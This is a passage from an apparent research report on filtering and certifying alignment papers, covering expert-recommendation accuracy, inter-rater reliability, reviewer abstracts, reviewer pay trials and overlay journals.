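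Bornmann tested whether the members' grades still predicted citations after adjusting for the journal. Among recommended papers, he estimated the share that ranked in the top 10% most cited in their field and year. Before the adjustment, the shares were about 40% for "good", 60% for "very good" and 73% for "exceptional". Afterwards they were 48%, 55% and 60%. The gap between the lowest and highest grades shrank from 33 percentage points to 12, so the grades overlapped heavily with the journal's reputation but contained some further information.

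A comparison within single journals found similar results. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2022) describes a study of 830 papers from four high-impact journals. The experts' picks had significantly more citations than other papers in *Nature Genetics*, *Nature Medicine* and *PLoS Biology*, but not in *Cell*.

The harshest assessment came from ecology, where Wardle (2010), in *Do 'Faculty of 1000' (F1000) ratings of ecological publications*, followed 1,530 papers that seven major journals published in 2005. F1000 members had picked 103 of them, but none of the 11 that later received more than 130 citations. Wardle suspected uneven coverage of topics, cronyism and a bias towards North American work.

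The members missed all 11, but someone who chose 103 of these papers at random would also do so almost half the time. If the members had found top papers at the 26% rate that Waltman and Costas measured, however, they would have missed all 11 only about 3% of the time. Their picks in ecology were probably worse than their picks elsewhere, but 11 papers are too few to estimate by how much. We also can't tell from these papers whether cronyism had anything to do with it.

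### Testing the picks against another panel

Allen, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Looking for Landmarks*, describe a test that doesn't depend on citations. They worked at the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds biomedical research, and wanted to know how good the papers from its grants were. They recruited 16 reviewers and paired them. Both members of a pair independently read each paper assigned to them within about six months of its publication and rated it a "landmark", a "major addition to knowledge", a "useful step forward" or "for the record".

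Allen and colleagues analysed 687 papers, and both reviewers rated 62 of them as at least a major addition to knowledge. Three years later, Faculty Opinions members had picked 25 of those 62, a recall of 40%. They had picked 48 of the 687 papers altogether, so their precision by the Wellcome panel's standard was 52%. Picking at random would have given a precision of about 9%.

These figures are higher than the ones for citations partly because the target was easier, at 9% of papers instead of 1%. They may also overstate the service's performance. Allen and colleagues left the journal's name on each paper, and their reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the journal's impact factor. If both groups of experts favoured papers in *Science* and *Nature*, they would agree more often, whatever the quality of the papers.

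Even so, this is the more useful test for an alignment filter to copy. It checks whether a second group of competent readers, working separately, would have wanted the same papers. An alignment panel can run it in weeks and can include forum posts that nobody cites formally.

### How often two experts agree

Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki used two sets of grades to see how much experts agree. In the first, two Wellcome reviewers had scored each of 716 papers. The second came from Faculty Opinions and covered 5,811 papers from 2005, of which 1,328 had grades from at least two members within a year of publication.

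Two Wellcome reviewers gave the same grade to 47% of papers, and two Faculty Opinions members did so for 50%. Most grades fell into one or two categories, so raters would have agreed about 40% of the time by chance. The correlation between two raters' scores for the same papers was 0.36 for the Wellcome reviewers and 0.26 for the Faculty Opinions members.

Bornmann later found similar results in a larger sample. Among 14,476 papers with exactly two recommendations, the members gave the same grade to 51%. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.14, compared with an average of 0.17 for journal referees across 48 studies. F1000's *Are we all done with citations?* (2014) accepted that agreement was low but noted that journal reviewers do no better. That is fair judging by kappa, but on a second measure of agreement Bornmann's figure was 0.21, compared with an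 average of 0.34 for journals.

All these figures concern grades, not the choice of papers. When two members both recommended a paper, they had already agreed that it was worth reading. The database can't show how often one member picked a paper that another had read and rejected, which is the disagreement that matters most for a filter.

The journal's reputation also seems to have influenced the grades. The grades correlated more strongly with the journal's impact factor (0.48 for Wellcome, 0.35 for Faculty Opinions) than with a second expert's grade. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki also found that, among Faculty Opinions papers with similar citation counts (90 to 110), members were about ten times as likely to call a paper "exceptional" if its journal's impact factor was above 20 as if it was below 10.

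Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki conclude that experts overrate papers in famous journals. That is probably true, but their comparison doesn't prove it. Citations are a noisy measure of merit, as the same researchers point out, so two papers with 100 citations each can differ a lot in quality. If *Nature*'s editors choose well, its papers might be better on average than papers elsewhere with the same number of citations. To separate bias from good editorial selection, someone would have to hide the journal's name from the raters.

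### How many raters a reliable score needs

Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki turned the inter-rater correlation into an estimate of how much of a score is error. They assume that the score s a rater gives a paper is the paper's merit m plus a random error e:

s = m + e

The errors are unrelated to merit, and one rater's errors are unrelated to another's. Call the variance of merit across papers Vm and the variance of the errors Ve (variance measures how widely a quantity is spread). The variance of the scores is then Vm + Ve. Two raters' scores for the same paper have only its merit in common, so their covariance, the amount by which they vary together, is Vm. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the scores gives the correlation:

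r = Vm / (Vm + Ve) = 1 / (1 + k), where k = Ve / Vm

This rearranges to k = 1/r − 1. The Wellcome correlation of 0.36 gives a k of 1.8, so the error variance was 1.8 times the variance in merit. For Faculty Opinions the ratio was 2.9. If the whole link between grades and impact factors is bias, the ratios rise to 5.5 for Wellcome and 4.8 for Faculty Opinions. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki think the true ratios lie between these estimates.

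They never define merit exactly. In this model, merit is whatever makes different raters' scores for a paper rise or fall together, so k measures disagreement among raters, and a panel that agreed on everything could still be wrong.

Asking more people helps because their errors partly cancel out. The average of n independent scores has an error variance of Ve/n. Its reliability, meaning the share of its variance that comes from merit, is:

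reliability = Vm / (Vm + Ve/n) = n / (n + k)

| Raters | k = 1.8 | k = 2.9 | k = 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

With the Faculty Opinions ratio of 2.9, it takes seven raters to reach a reliability of 0.7, but most Faculty Opinions papers had only one. It would take five raters with the lower ratio of 1.8 and twelve with a ratio of 4.8.

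Arb Research lists roughly 800 items in a year, so reading each one seven times would mean 5,600 readings. At an hour each, that would occupy about three people full-time for a year, not counting time spent on the thousands of candidates that didn't make the list. Real panels do far less reading per item. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki describe a 19-member panel in Britain's 2008 assessment of university research that had to score about 9,000 outputs. With two readers for each output, every member had nearly 1,000 to read within a few months.

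A filter can be useful with much lower reliability. Suppose that merit and scoring errors both follow a bell curve and the filter passes the tenth of papers with the highest scores. The average merit of its picks then exceeds that of all papers by the margin a perfect judge would achieve, multiplied by the square root of the filter's reliability. One rater with a reliability of 0.26 achieves 51% of the perfect judge's margin, and seven raters achieve 84%. The first rater contributes more than the next six combined, which helps to explain how Faculty Opinions could find highly cited papers at twelve times the rate of chance even though its members often disagreed on grades.

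For weekly alerts, then, using a single expert gives good results for the effort. A panel that wants to award a prize or publish a ranking needs finer distinctions between papers, so it should collect more scores for those near the top. Otherwise, luck will decide much of the order.

The formula also assumes that raters make independent mistakes. If all seven admire the same laboratory, they will all overrate its papers, and averaging won't remove that error. Because the error makes their scores agree, the calculation would treat it as merit. Seven raters from one school of thought could therefore look very reliable.

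Referees can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may notice different things. Bornmann repeats an example from *Nature* in which one referee liked a paper's theory, a second found no fault with one of its techniques, and a third found a flaw in its other technique. The editor weighed the flaw and rejected the paper. The average of the three scores would probably have been quite favourable. An alignment panel needs a way for one member to stop a recommendation by pointing to a specific error, and it should recruit people who will look for different kinds of error.

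### Three replies on behalf of the service

F1000 and several researchers have objected to using citations as the measure of success. F1000's *Isn't all expert peer review subjective?* calls them a flawed measure of impact and says that some of the most cited papers are fraudulent. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki partly agree. They estimate from the Wellcome data that chance and other errors account for at least 1.5 times as much of the variance in citations as merit does. Under their model, even a perfect judge of merit would produce scores that correlate with citations at no more than 1/√(1 + 1.5), or 0.63. The Wellcome reviewers' correlation of 0.38 is therefore closer to a perfect judge's result than it would seem if the maximum were 1.

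Some kinds of paper also attract more citations than others. Du and colleagues compared scores and citations for 28,254 papers. Papers with high scores but few citations more often had labels such as "interesting hypothesis", "refutation" or "changes clinical practice". Doctors can change how they treat patients because of a paper they never cite. Reviews and clinical trials more often had many citations and low scores. In alignment, a widely used benchmark would probably collect more citations than an argument that persuaded a company to abandon a training method.

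Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2012), in *The validation of (advanced) bibliometric indicators through peer assessments*, reversed the usual test by using the grades to judge citation measures. They argue that experts judge a paper's importance, accuracy and impact, while citations reflect only impact, so citations should explain at most a third of the variation in grades. The best of their seven measures explained 20%. The limit of a third assumes that experts give the three qualities equal weight, which nobody has shown, and the sample was only 125 papers. Other researchers have still continued to use the grades as a standard for citation measures, as in *How well does I3 perform for impact measurement* (2019).

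Team size also seems to distort members' grades less than it distorts citation counts. Kousha and Thelwall report a study of 16,557 papers in which the numbers of authors, institutions and countries together explained only 1% of the variation in members' grades, while the number of authors alone explained 7.7% of the variation in citation scores.

Another reply is that the inter-rater correlation may be lower for Faculty Opinions because its members already considered all the papers good, and raters agree less about how to rank papers of similar quality. In the formula, a narrower range of merit reduces Vm and so raises k. If the members made errors as large as the Wellcome reviewers' but Vm were 38% lower, k would rise from 1.8 to 2.9, which would account for the whole difference between the two groups. However, members could read a colleague's recommendation before writing their own, which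 could have increased their agreement.

The last reply is that Faculty Opinions aimed to draw attention to work that people would otherwise overlook, and citations are a poor guide to whether it succeeded. F1000 kept a ranking of such work, limited to journals that readers were less likely to follow. The Scientist's *Top 7 hidden jewels* gives an example. By F1000's count, 85% of all picks came from specialised or less well-known journals.

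That percentage is misleading without the number of papers in each group. In Waltman and Costas's data, journals averaging more than 50 citations published 0.9% of the papers and received 14.4% of the picks. Members therefore picked about 36% of the papers in those journals and 2% of the rest. The 36% is consistent with F1000's own figures in *Numbering the watchmen*, which are about 40% for research papers in *Nature* and 30% for those in *Science*.

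A reader commenting on The Scholarly Kitchen's *Can F1000 Recommendations Predict Future Citations?* (2013) suggested that F1000 would be most useful if its members looked for excellent papers in marginal journals, but added that one could hardly ask volunteers to search through them all. An alignment filter could pay people to do the equivalent, which would be searching through posts by unknown authors with few votes. A panel whose members only recommend what they have already noticed will seldom find the good ones.

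### Checks an alignment panel could run

Faculty Opinions left it to outsiders to find these weaknesses, years after its experts picked the papers. From the start, an alignment panel can collect the data needed to check for them.

Two members should first rate the same papers, each submitting a score before seeing the other's, and the organiser should save both scores. Kousha and Thelwall likewise recommend recording, in Britain's national assessment, how often reviewers agree before they discuss their scores. The sample should come from all the candidates, because agreement on the chosen papers alone will look too low, for the reason given above. The organiser should also compare members' average scores, since some people score more generously than others.

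A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how many raters are needed. If two raters' scores for 100 papers have a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.47, so a reliability of 0.7 could require anywhere from 3 to 19 raters. With 400 papers and the same correlation, the interval narrows to between 0.21 and 0.39, or 4 to 9 raters. A panel that double-rates eight papers a week would reach 400 in a year.

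The same exercise can test whether raters favour famous names. For each paper in the sample, the organiser randomly decides whether a rater sees the authors, their employer and the site where it appeared. If papers from a well-known laboratory score higher when raters can see its name, the difference measures bias directly, without relying on citations. In a field this small, raters will recognise some papers anyway. They should say so, and the organiser can analyse those scores separately.

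The panel also needs to check the papers it left out. Suppose it considers 60 candidates a week and picks 10, which leaves 2,600 unpicked papers in a year. The organiser draws 200 of these at random and mixes them into the members' normal reading, without revealing that the panel has already passed over them. Suppose the members judge that 6 of the 200 deserved a place. At that rate, the panel missed 78 papers in the year. If 260 of the panel's 520 picks also meet the standard, recall is 260 out of 338, or 77%. Because 6 is a small number, the true figure could be from about 61% to 88%.

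That range is wide, but it would be enough to distinguish a panel with 77% recall from one with 26%, the recall of Faculty Opinions. Drawing extra papers from areas where the panel has few experts would show whether its misses are concentrated there. Members could also give a one-line reason for each paper they read and reject, which would take very little time and fill the largest gap in the Faculty Opinions data.

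After two years, the panel should return to a sample of both picked and unpicked papers. New raters, who don't know which papers were picked, would look for evidence that wasn't available at first. They would check whether anyone has reproduced the result or found an error in it, and whether a developer has changed how it trains or tests a model because of it. They can also consider citations, but should give more weight to whether a claim held up, because the panel's own recommendation may have brought a paper some of its citations. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki raise this possibility about Faculty Opinions.

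Two years is a compromise. Allen and colleagues warn that some papers are "slow burners" whose value takes time to emerge, but an experiment on a particular language model may have little practical use by then. The panel could repeat the exercise after five years for theoretical work.

Finally, members should disclose their ties to authors. Faculty Opinions required this too, but so many alignment researchers have worked together that a general request to declare conflicts leaves too much to each member's judgement. The panel should define a tie as a shared employer or funder, a supervisor or student, or a co-author within the past three years. It can then publish the ties beside each pick and compare how common they are among picks and among candidates.

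If panel members have ties to 20% of the candidates but 40% of the picks, they may be favouring their friends, or they may work with the field's best researchers. If the picks with ties get clearly lower blind scores than the other picks, the panel has probably been applying a lower standard to people it knows.

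## Writing assessments for readers, and paying reviewers

A panel that runs all of these checks may produce reliable scores, but a score leaves out most of what the reviewers learned, and an accept-or-reject decision leaves out even more. Suppose two reviewers read a paper for a journal. One works through the main proof and finds it correct, but thinks it assumes too much about how AI systems behave. The other notices that the only experiment used one small model. Both think the paper is worth publishing, so the journal accepts it. A theorist who would grant the assumption and an engineer who was about to rely on the experiment both learn only that the paper was accepted.

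If the journal rejects the paper, outsiders learn nothing, and reviewers at the next journal have to find the same problems again.

Some machine-learning conferences publish their reviews in full. This keeps the detail, but reviewers may be less frank in public. Readers also have to follow a long exchange, and the authors may have fixed many of the problems by the end of it. The Unjournal, eLife and the Alignment Journal have each tried to give readers something shorter that still explains what the reviewers thought.

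### Ratings, fixed terms and prose

The Unjournal commissions and publishes independent evaluations of research in economics, forecasting and policy, including AI governance. It pays its evaluators, typically a few hundred dollars each. They write a report and rate the paper from 0 to 100 against other recent work in its area, overall and on criteria such as methods and openness. For each rating, they also give a 90% interval, a range they are 90% sure contains the right value.

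The intervals let readers tell a confident judgement from a guess. Suppose one evaluator gives a paper 80, with an interval from 65 to 95, and another gives it 55, with an interval from 50 to 60. The plain average is 67.5. A standard statistical method weights each rating by the inverse square of its interval's width. The second interval is a third as wide, so the second rating counts nine times as much and the average falls to 57.5. The weighting only helps if evaluators judge their own certainty well, because an overconfident one would dominate the result.

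Visitors can help choose papers through the Unjournal's *Research candidates for evaluation*, a public dashboard that also scores papers from 0 to 100. These scores measure how much a paper needs an evaluation, so the Unjournal warns visitors that a high score doesn't mean the research is good. An alignment filter that publishes scores for both priority and quality should put them on different scales.

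eLife, a biology journal, stopped making accept-or-reject decisions after review in 2023. Its editors still choose which preprints to send to reviewers. The journal then publishes every reviewed preprint with the reviews and a short assessment, even if the reviewers thought poorly of it. The assessment uses fixed terms, listed here from lowest to highest:

- **Significance:** useful, valuable, important, fundamental, landmark.
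- **Strength of evidence:** inadequate, incomplete, solid, convincing, compelling, exceptional.

An assessment can therefore describe a finding as important and its evidence as incomplete. Many alignment papers would probably fit that description, and a single grade can't express it.

Readers don't always understand the terms as eLife intended. *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary* (Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people with graduate degrees to rate hypothetical studies described in eLife's terms. Only 20% put the significance terms in the intended order, and only 15% did so for strength of evidence, where it isn't obvious whether "compelling" ranks above "convincing". With the researchers' own plainer vocabulary, the figures were 62% and 67%. An alignment filter could keep eLife's two scales and use plainer words.

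*An Alignment Journal* (Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plans for the Alignment Journal, a new journal run by and for alignment researchers. Every published paper carries the authors' own abstract and a reviewer abstract, a short public assessment that one of the reviewers writes for prospective readers. The journal, which now calls these assessments "review summaries", uses neither ratings nor fixed terms.

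| | Unjournal | eLife | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text for readers | Full evaluations | Short assessment, plus reviews | Reviewer abstract of one to three paragraphs |
| Grades | 0–100 ratings | Two sets of fixed terms | None |
| Uncertainty | 90% intervals | In the wording | In the wording |
| Papers the reviewers think weak | Published with the evaluations | Published with the assessment | Not published |
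| Authors' recourse | Public reply | Public reply or revision | Request changes or withdraw |
| Pays reviewers | Yes | No | Yes |

Riedel and colleagues thought numerical scores would probably suggest more precision than peer review can provide. The low agreement between raters at Faculty Opinions and the Wellcome Trust supports this view. But readers can't sort a list of papers by written assessments. The journal plans to mark outstanding papers with a few awards, some given at acceptance and others later, such as a paper of the year. Riedel and colleagues acknowledge that editors would then confer most of the prestige through a process less transparent than review and harder to appeal.

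### What a good reviewer abstract contains

The organisers first tried reviewer abstracts for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 edition of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical and conceptual alignment research. They asked for 150 to 500 words covering caveats, strengths, weaknesses and the paper's relation to earlier work. They told reviewers not to give an overall verdict, and to describe any weakness so that readers could judge it without relying on the reviewer's reputation.

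One of the ODYSSEY papers, by Aryeh Brill, presents a mathematical model of how an AI system would divide its limited capacity between skills for single tasks and general skills that help with all of them. Brill reports in the abstract that general capabilities emerge abruptly once a model is large enough. Someone reading quickly could take that as a prediction about what happens during language model training.

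The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, rules out that reading by explaining that nothing in the model learns. The model calculates the best way to divide a fixed capacity, and leaves out training, data supply and computing costs. The abrupt change appears when one compares systems of different capacities, and isn't evidence of how a single system changes over time.

Saurous also distinguishes Brill's additions from what Brill took from earlier work, and reports that the computational experiments came close to the approximate solution. He picks out the abrupt change as the most surprising result and calls another finding more of a sanity check. He says the paper has a lot of algebra for the amount of intuition it offers, and doesn't explain why so many general skills appear at once above the threshold. He also finds it unclear which values of the model's parameters are realistic, or how far to believe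 the model at all.

A reader could decide from this whether to spend an afternoon on the paper. Saurous leaves out only who should read it, which the journal also wants in a reviewer abstract. Daniel Alexander Herrmann includes this in his abstract for another ODYSSEY paper, on decision theory. He recommends the paper to people interested in the particular theory it discusses or in how to compare decision theories, and warns that anyone hoping for surprising theorems may be disappointed.

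Authors have some control over the text. They don't have to endorse it, but if they can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change a passage, they can withdraw the paper and nothing appears. Riedel and colleagues expected conflict over this at ODYSSEY and saw very little. That is encouraging, though some reviewers might have softened their criticism to avoid an argument. A filter that assesses papers without the authors' involvement avoids this problem but loses their help in catching a reviewer's mistakes.

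### From conference proceedings to a journal

The journal grew out of the proceedings of the first ILIAD conference, which had about 120 attendees in 2024. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) reported in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that the nine papers in those proceedings took more than eight months to come out. The organisers had assigned each author two papers to review at random, so they often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also lacked experience, found it hard to apply a consistent standard, and had other priorities.

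They had worried most about getting enough submissions, but they received enough and thought the overall quality was good. For ODYSSEY, they set a target of two months, offered to pay reviewers, and introduced the reviewer abstract.

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel give two reasons why alignment needs its own venue. First, machine-learning conferences favour near-term questions that researchers can test by experiment, so more abstract work tends to appear on forums or in private discussion, where it may never get careful expert criticism. Second, traditional academics often find such work sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while many alignment researchers find academia slow and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organisers think both sides are partly right and hope that a shared venue will draw on the strengths of each.

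### What the Alignment Journal accepts

The journal covers the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI systems. A paper's main claim must matter independently of any particular model, dataset or benchmark. It could be a theorem, a proof that something is impossible, or an argument precise enough to be wrong. The journal also welcomes experiments that test such a claim, and rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems. It seeks more negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts to formalise an idea.

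Reviewers and editors apply three criteria:

- **Correctness:** the claims deserve belief, and the authors display caveats as prominently as their seriousness requires.
- **Insight:** the paper advances a principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score is not enough, but a good synthesis of existing work can qualify.
- **Value:** for at least some alignment researchers, the paper is the most valuable thing they could read now.

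The last criterion is unusually demanding because it compares the paper with everything else a researcher might read that week. It is also the closest to what readers want from a filter. Most journals require only that a paper add something to the literature, and many papers that do so aren't worth the time it takes to read them.

The journal's editors decline much of the field's work without review, including dataset papers, interpretability findings that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish, tests of capabilities with no conceptual advance, and attack or defence results that don't engage with theory. Attacks on current models were among the busiest areas in Arb Research's review, and the editors would probably decline most of those papers for not engaging with theory. A general alignment filter could use the journal's decisions to certify theoretical work, but it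 would need another source for most experiments.

Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research and one of the two managing editors, explains part of this caution in replies to readers. He says the journal can review a subject well only if it has a good editor for it. He also thinks that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal in a contested field, which makes philosophy harder to include. But he adds that a journal that excluded the work that matters would be pointless, and he invites readers to list philosophy papers it should accept.

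Every submission must already be on a standard preprint server, such as arXiv, or PhilPapers for philosophy, under the authors' names. Authors must therefore turn a forum post into a preprint before submitting it. The journal resembles an overlay journal in this respect, although it also plans to publish its own formatted versions. The journal is archival, so authors can't publish the same paper in another journal or conference, though it will consider a substantial extension of a conference paper.

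Eight senior editors decide what the journal accepts. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the philosopher Seth Lazar, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment. For each paper, they usually recruit an action editor to run the review, and the full board hears appeals. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and Scott Aaronson, give strategic advice but don't normally handle papers. An adviser can also agree to hear complaints against editors.

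The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added some support, and NTT Research contributed in kind. Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit that runs research fellowships, is the journal's legal home until it becomes independent.

### Choosing reviewers and protecting their names

The journal lists papers publicly once they pass the editors' first check, and any researcher can volunteer to review one. Editors judge volunteers on their expertise, as they would any other reviewer. Riedel and colleagues point out that the successful journal SciPost Physics already invites reports this way. They expect people who choose a paper out of interest to write better reviews, which is plausible given the first ILIAD proceedings, where reviewers were assigned to papers at random.

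Volunteers may also be the authors' friends or rivals. Riedel and colleagues think this risk is no greater than with reviewers the authors suggest, of whom an editor typically invites at most one. An editor could also accept at most one volunteer per paper, so that at least one reviewer has no prior wish to see the paper succeed or fail.

A public list also reveals rejections, because anyone can see that a paper went under review but was never published. This could discourage some authors, but most feedback the organisers received on the idea was favourable.

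Reviewers know who the authors are, but authors don't learn the reviewers' names during the review. The discussion is private. If the journal accepts the paper, it normally reveals the reviewers' names. If it rejects the paper, the reviewers stay anonymous, but authors who think they were treated unfairly can publish the exchange. Under the tentative April plan, reviewers may also post their own comments.

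Anonymity protects junior researchers who criticise powerful ones, but language models have badly weakened that protection. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study in which Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer from the text alone in 56% of private peer reviews. If that rate applied to alignment reviews and each identification were independent, an author with three anonymous reviews could identify at least one reviewer 91% of the time. The rate could be higher in this field, where many researchers have written publicly for years on the same few forums.

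Riedel and colleagues concede that the journal can't stop an author from running a private review through a model to identify the reviewer, and say they may help reviewers disguise their writing if this becomes a problem. Going by the figures Weinberg reports, it already is a problem. The journal could offer to have a language model rewrite each review in a neutral style before the authors see it, with the reviewer checking that the meaning is unchanged. Until then, it should tell reviewers that they may not stay anonymous.

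### Opening to submissions

The Alignment Journal began with invited papers, then opened submissions to everyone on schedule. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced the opening on 22 October. The journal's home page then showed four papers under review. One proves a result about when a panel of possibly misaligned AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions. Another reviews 23 proposed ways of controlling superintelligent AI, focusing on their limitations.

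The four papers needed nine reviewers between them and had three, and two of the papers had none. Four papers are too few to show how well the promise of payment attracts reviewers.

Riedel has said he would eventually like to get from submission to publication in about a month. The proposed four-week deadline for reviews would use up nearly all of that, leaving little time to find reviewers or revise the paper.

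### What reviewers would earn

For ODYSSEY, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. They put the cost at about $850 a paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus $100 for the abstract. As of April 2026 they had not yet issued the payments.

The $300 average is halfway between the two rates, so if every review earned one rate or the other, half must have been graded excellent. The organisers had originally reserved the higher rate for unusually good work. Generous grading keeps reviewers happy but makes the bonus less of a reward for extra care.

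The journal intends to pay more, with roughly $500 to $2,000 for each review and an average of about $3,000 for each paper. Riedel and colleagues give an example schedule, which amounts to this formula:

pay = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 if the reviewer writes the abstract

Here q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, the page count excludes appendices, and the deadline is four weeks. A reviewer who delivers a standard review of a 20-page paper a week early earns $500 + $100 = $600. A reviewer who delivers an excellent review of the same paper two weeks early and also writes the abstract earns $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500.

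The schedule rewards quality more than speed for all but the shortest papers. For a 20-page paper, an excellent grade adds $500, and each week of delay costs $100. A reviewer who needs an extra week to turn a standard review into an excellent one therefore earns $400 more. For a five-page paper, the excellent grade adds only $200, so the reviewer gains just $100 by taking the extra week.

Suppose a 20-page paper has three reviewers, one earning $1,500 and the other two $600 each. The total is $2,700, close to the journal's planned average. The journal also has to pay for reviews of papers it rejects. If it accepted half of the papers it reviewed, each published paper would cost it $5,100, made up of $2,700 for that paper and $2,400 for a rejected one, which needs no abstract.

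Riedel and colleagues defend the expense by comparing it with the cost of producing a typical American research paper, which they put at $50,000 to $200,000 including salaries. A $3,000 review would increase that cost by 1.5% to 6%. That seems reasonable if the review catches an error that other researchers would have built on, or saves a few dozen of them from reading the wrong paper.

### Trials of payment at other journals

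ODYSSEY's reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer the authors after the conference. Payment or the conference deadline might explain the promptness. The organisers did not run ODYSSEY as a controlled experiment, so it cannot separate the two effects.

*What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) reports the most informative trial, which assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. The first had the usual six-week deadline, the second had four weeks, and the third had four weeks plus a $100 gift card for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish their turnaround times. The shorter deadline cut the median review time from 48 days to 36, and adding the gift card cut it to 28. Telling referees that their times would be published had a much smaller effect overall, though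 it worked better on tenured professors. The researchers found little sign that faster reviews were worse.

More than half of the total improvement came from a shorter deadline, which cost nothing. The $100 payment also depended on speed, as the Alignment Journal's early bonus does.

*Critical Care Medicine*, a medical journal, tested a flat payment instead. Cotton, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, report that the journal alternated between periods of offering reviewers $250 and periods of offering nothing. It invited 715 people in all. About 53% of those offered money agreed to review, compared with 48% of those offered nothing, and about 50% completed a review, compared with 42%. The paid reviews arrived roughly a day sooner and were of similar quality.

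For every 100 people it invited, then, the journal paid for 50 reviews, 42 of which it would have had for free. That comes to about $1,600 for each of the eight additional reviews.

*Biology Open* got a much bigger improvement with a different design. *Fast & Fair peer review* (Gorelick and Clark, 2025) reports that the journal recruited a pool of reviewers in advance, paid them £220 a review, and held them to a deadline of a few days. Authors got a first decision in 4.6 working days on average, compared with about 38 days under the usual process, and the editors were satisfied with the quality. There was no randomised comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to the payment. Recruiting reviewers in advance also removed the weeks that editors normally spend looking for them, and people who sign up for a fast scheme are probably fast reviewers.

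The trials support using short deadlines and a standing pool of reviewers, with payment tied to prompt delivery, but they give no reason to expect better reviews. The Alignment Journal's bonus for excellence remains untested, since flat fees and bonuses for speed don't reward reviewers for thinking harder about a proof.

The journal could test the early bonus by offering it to a random half of its reviewers. If review times had a standard deviation of two weeks, about 63 reviews in each group would give the journal an 80% chance of detecting a one-week difference. It would need about 600 invitations in each group to detect an effect on completed reviews as large as the one at *Critical Care Medicine*, so it should probably test for an effect on speed first. To compare quality, researchers who don't know what each reviewer was offered could grade the reports.

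### Objections to paying, and the journal's replies

Payment can weaken people's wish to help. Riedel and colleagues mention the case of Israeli day-care centres, where parents came later after the centres introduced a fine for lateness, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. In the economics trial, referees were no slower after the gift cards stopped than they would otherwise have been, which is reassuring. But $100 is a small sum to a professor, and $1,500 might well change how people think about reviewing. The journal has promised to adjust or scrap the scheme if it does harm.

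Some of the best reviewers can't accept money. This applies to most staff of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and to many foreign students in the United States. The journal will offer to donate their fee to a non-profit of their choice, but admits this is a much weaker incentive. Paying for their travel instead generally doesn't help, because American tax and visa rules still treat it as compensation.

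Reviewers may also resent an editor rating their work as merely standard, or suspect that the editor pays more for favourable reviews. ODYSSEY's rule was to pay the same for positive and negative reviews. For the journal, Riedel and colleagues suggest that reviewers could help grade one another, though in a small field some may hold grudges. As a simple check on whether favourable reviews earn more, the journal could publish the average payment for reviews that recommended acceptance and for those that recommended rejection.

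Editors might also overpay people they know, and outsiders may see the scheme as a way for researchers to pass philanthropic money to each other. The journal has promised to publish aggregate data about its process, which should help. In April it still hadn't decided on a conflict-of-interest policy. An editor who co-authored a paper with a reviewer last year shouldn't decide whether that person's review was excellent.

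One reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered to fund the journal in the hope of making their favoured kind of research more prestigious. Riedel replied that the money would not be worth the risk of being biased or appearing so. The journal would need a disclosure on every paper by a funder's employee, and rules to keep the editor and reviewers impartial. He would consider personal donations from current or former employees, and hopes for a broad range of funders like arXiv's.

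A company could influence the journal through its employees as well as its money. One of the senior editors, Benjamin Van Roy, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and one of the advisers, Jacob Tsimerman, works on AI safety at OpenAI. The journal would struggle to find enough qualified people if it excluded everyone with such ties, but it can keep those people away from papers by their own employer and its direct competitors. An employee whose wealth is mostly company shares has much the same interest in the company's reputation as the company itself, so the journal should apply the same disclosure rules to that employee's personal donations as to the company's.

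## Certifying preprints through overlay journals

The Alignment Journal requires a preprint but publishes its own version of each paper it accepts. An overlay journal instead leaves each accepted paper on the repository where its authors posted it. Mathematicians and physicists have run such journals for years on very small budgets, which makes the model attractive for alignment research, where researchers already post much of their work publicly.

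### One paper's route to acceptance

Suppose two researchers have proved a theorem about when a weak AI system can supervise a stronger one. They post the paper on arXiv, which gives it an identifier and labels it version 1. On the overlay journal's website, they enter the identifier and version number instead of uploading a manuscript.

An editor then invites reviewers. *Episciences* (Barthonnat and Tournoy, 2025) explains how this works on the French platform of that name, which hosts overlay journals. The reviewers can be anonymous, but the authors' names are already on the preprint. If the reviewers find that one step of the proof needs a stronger assumption, the authors add it and post version 2 on arXiv, where the reviewers check the change.

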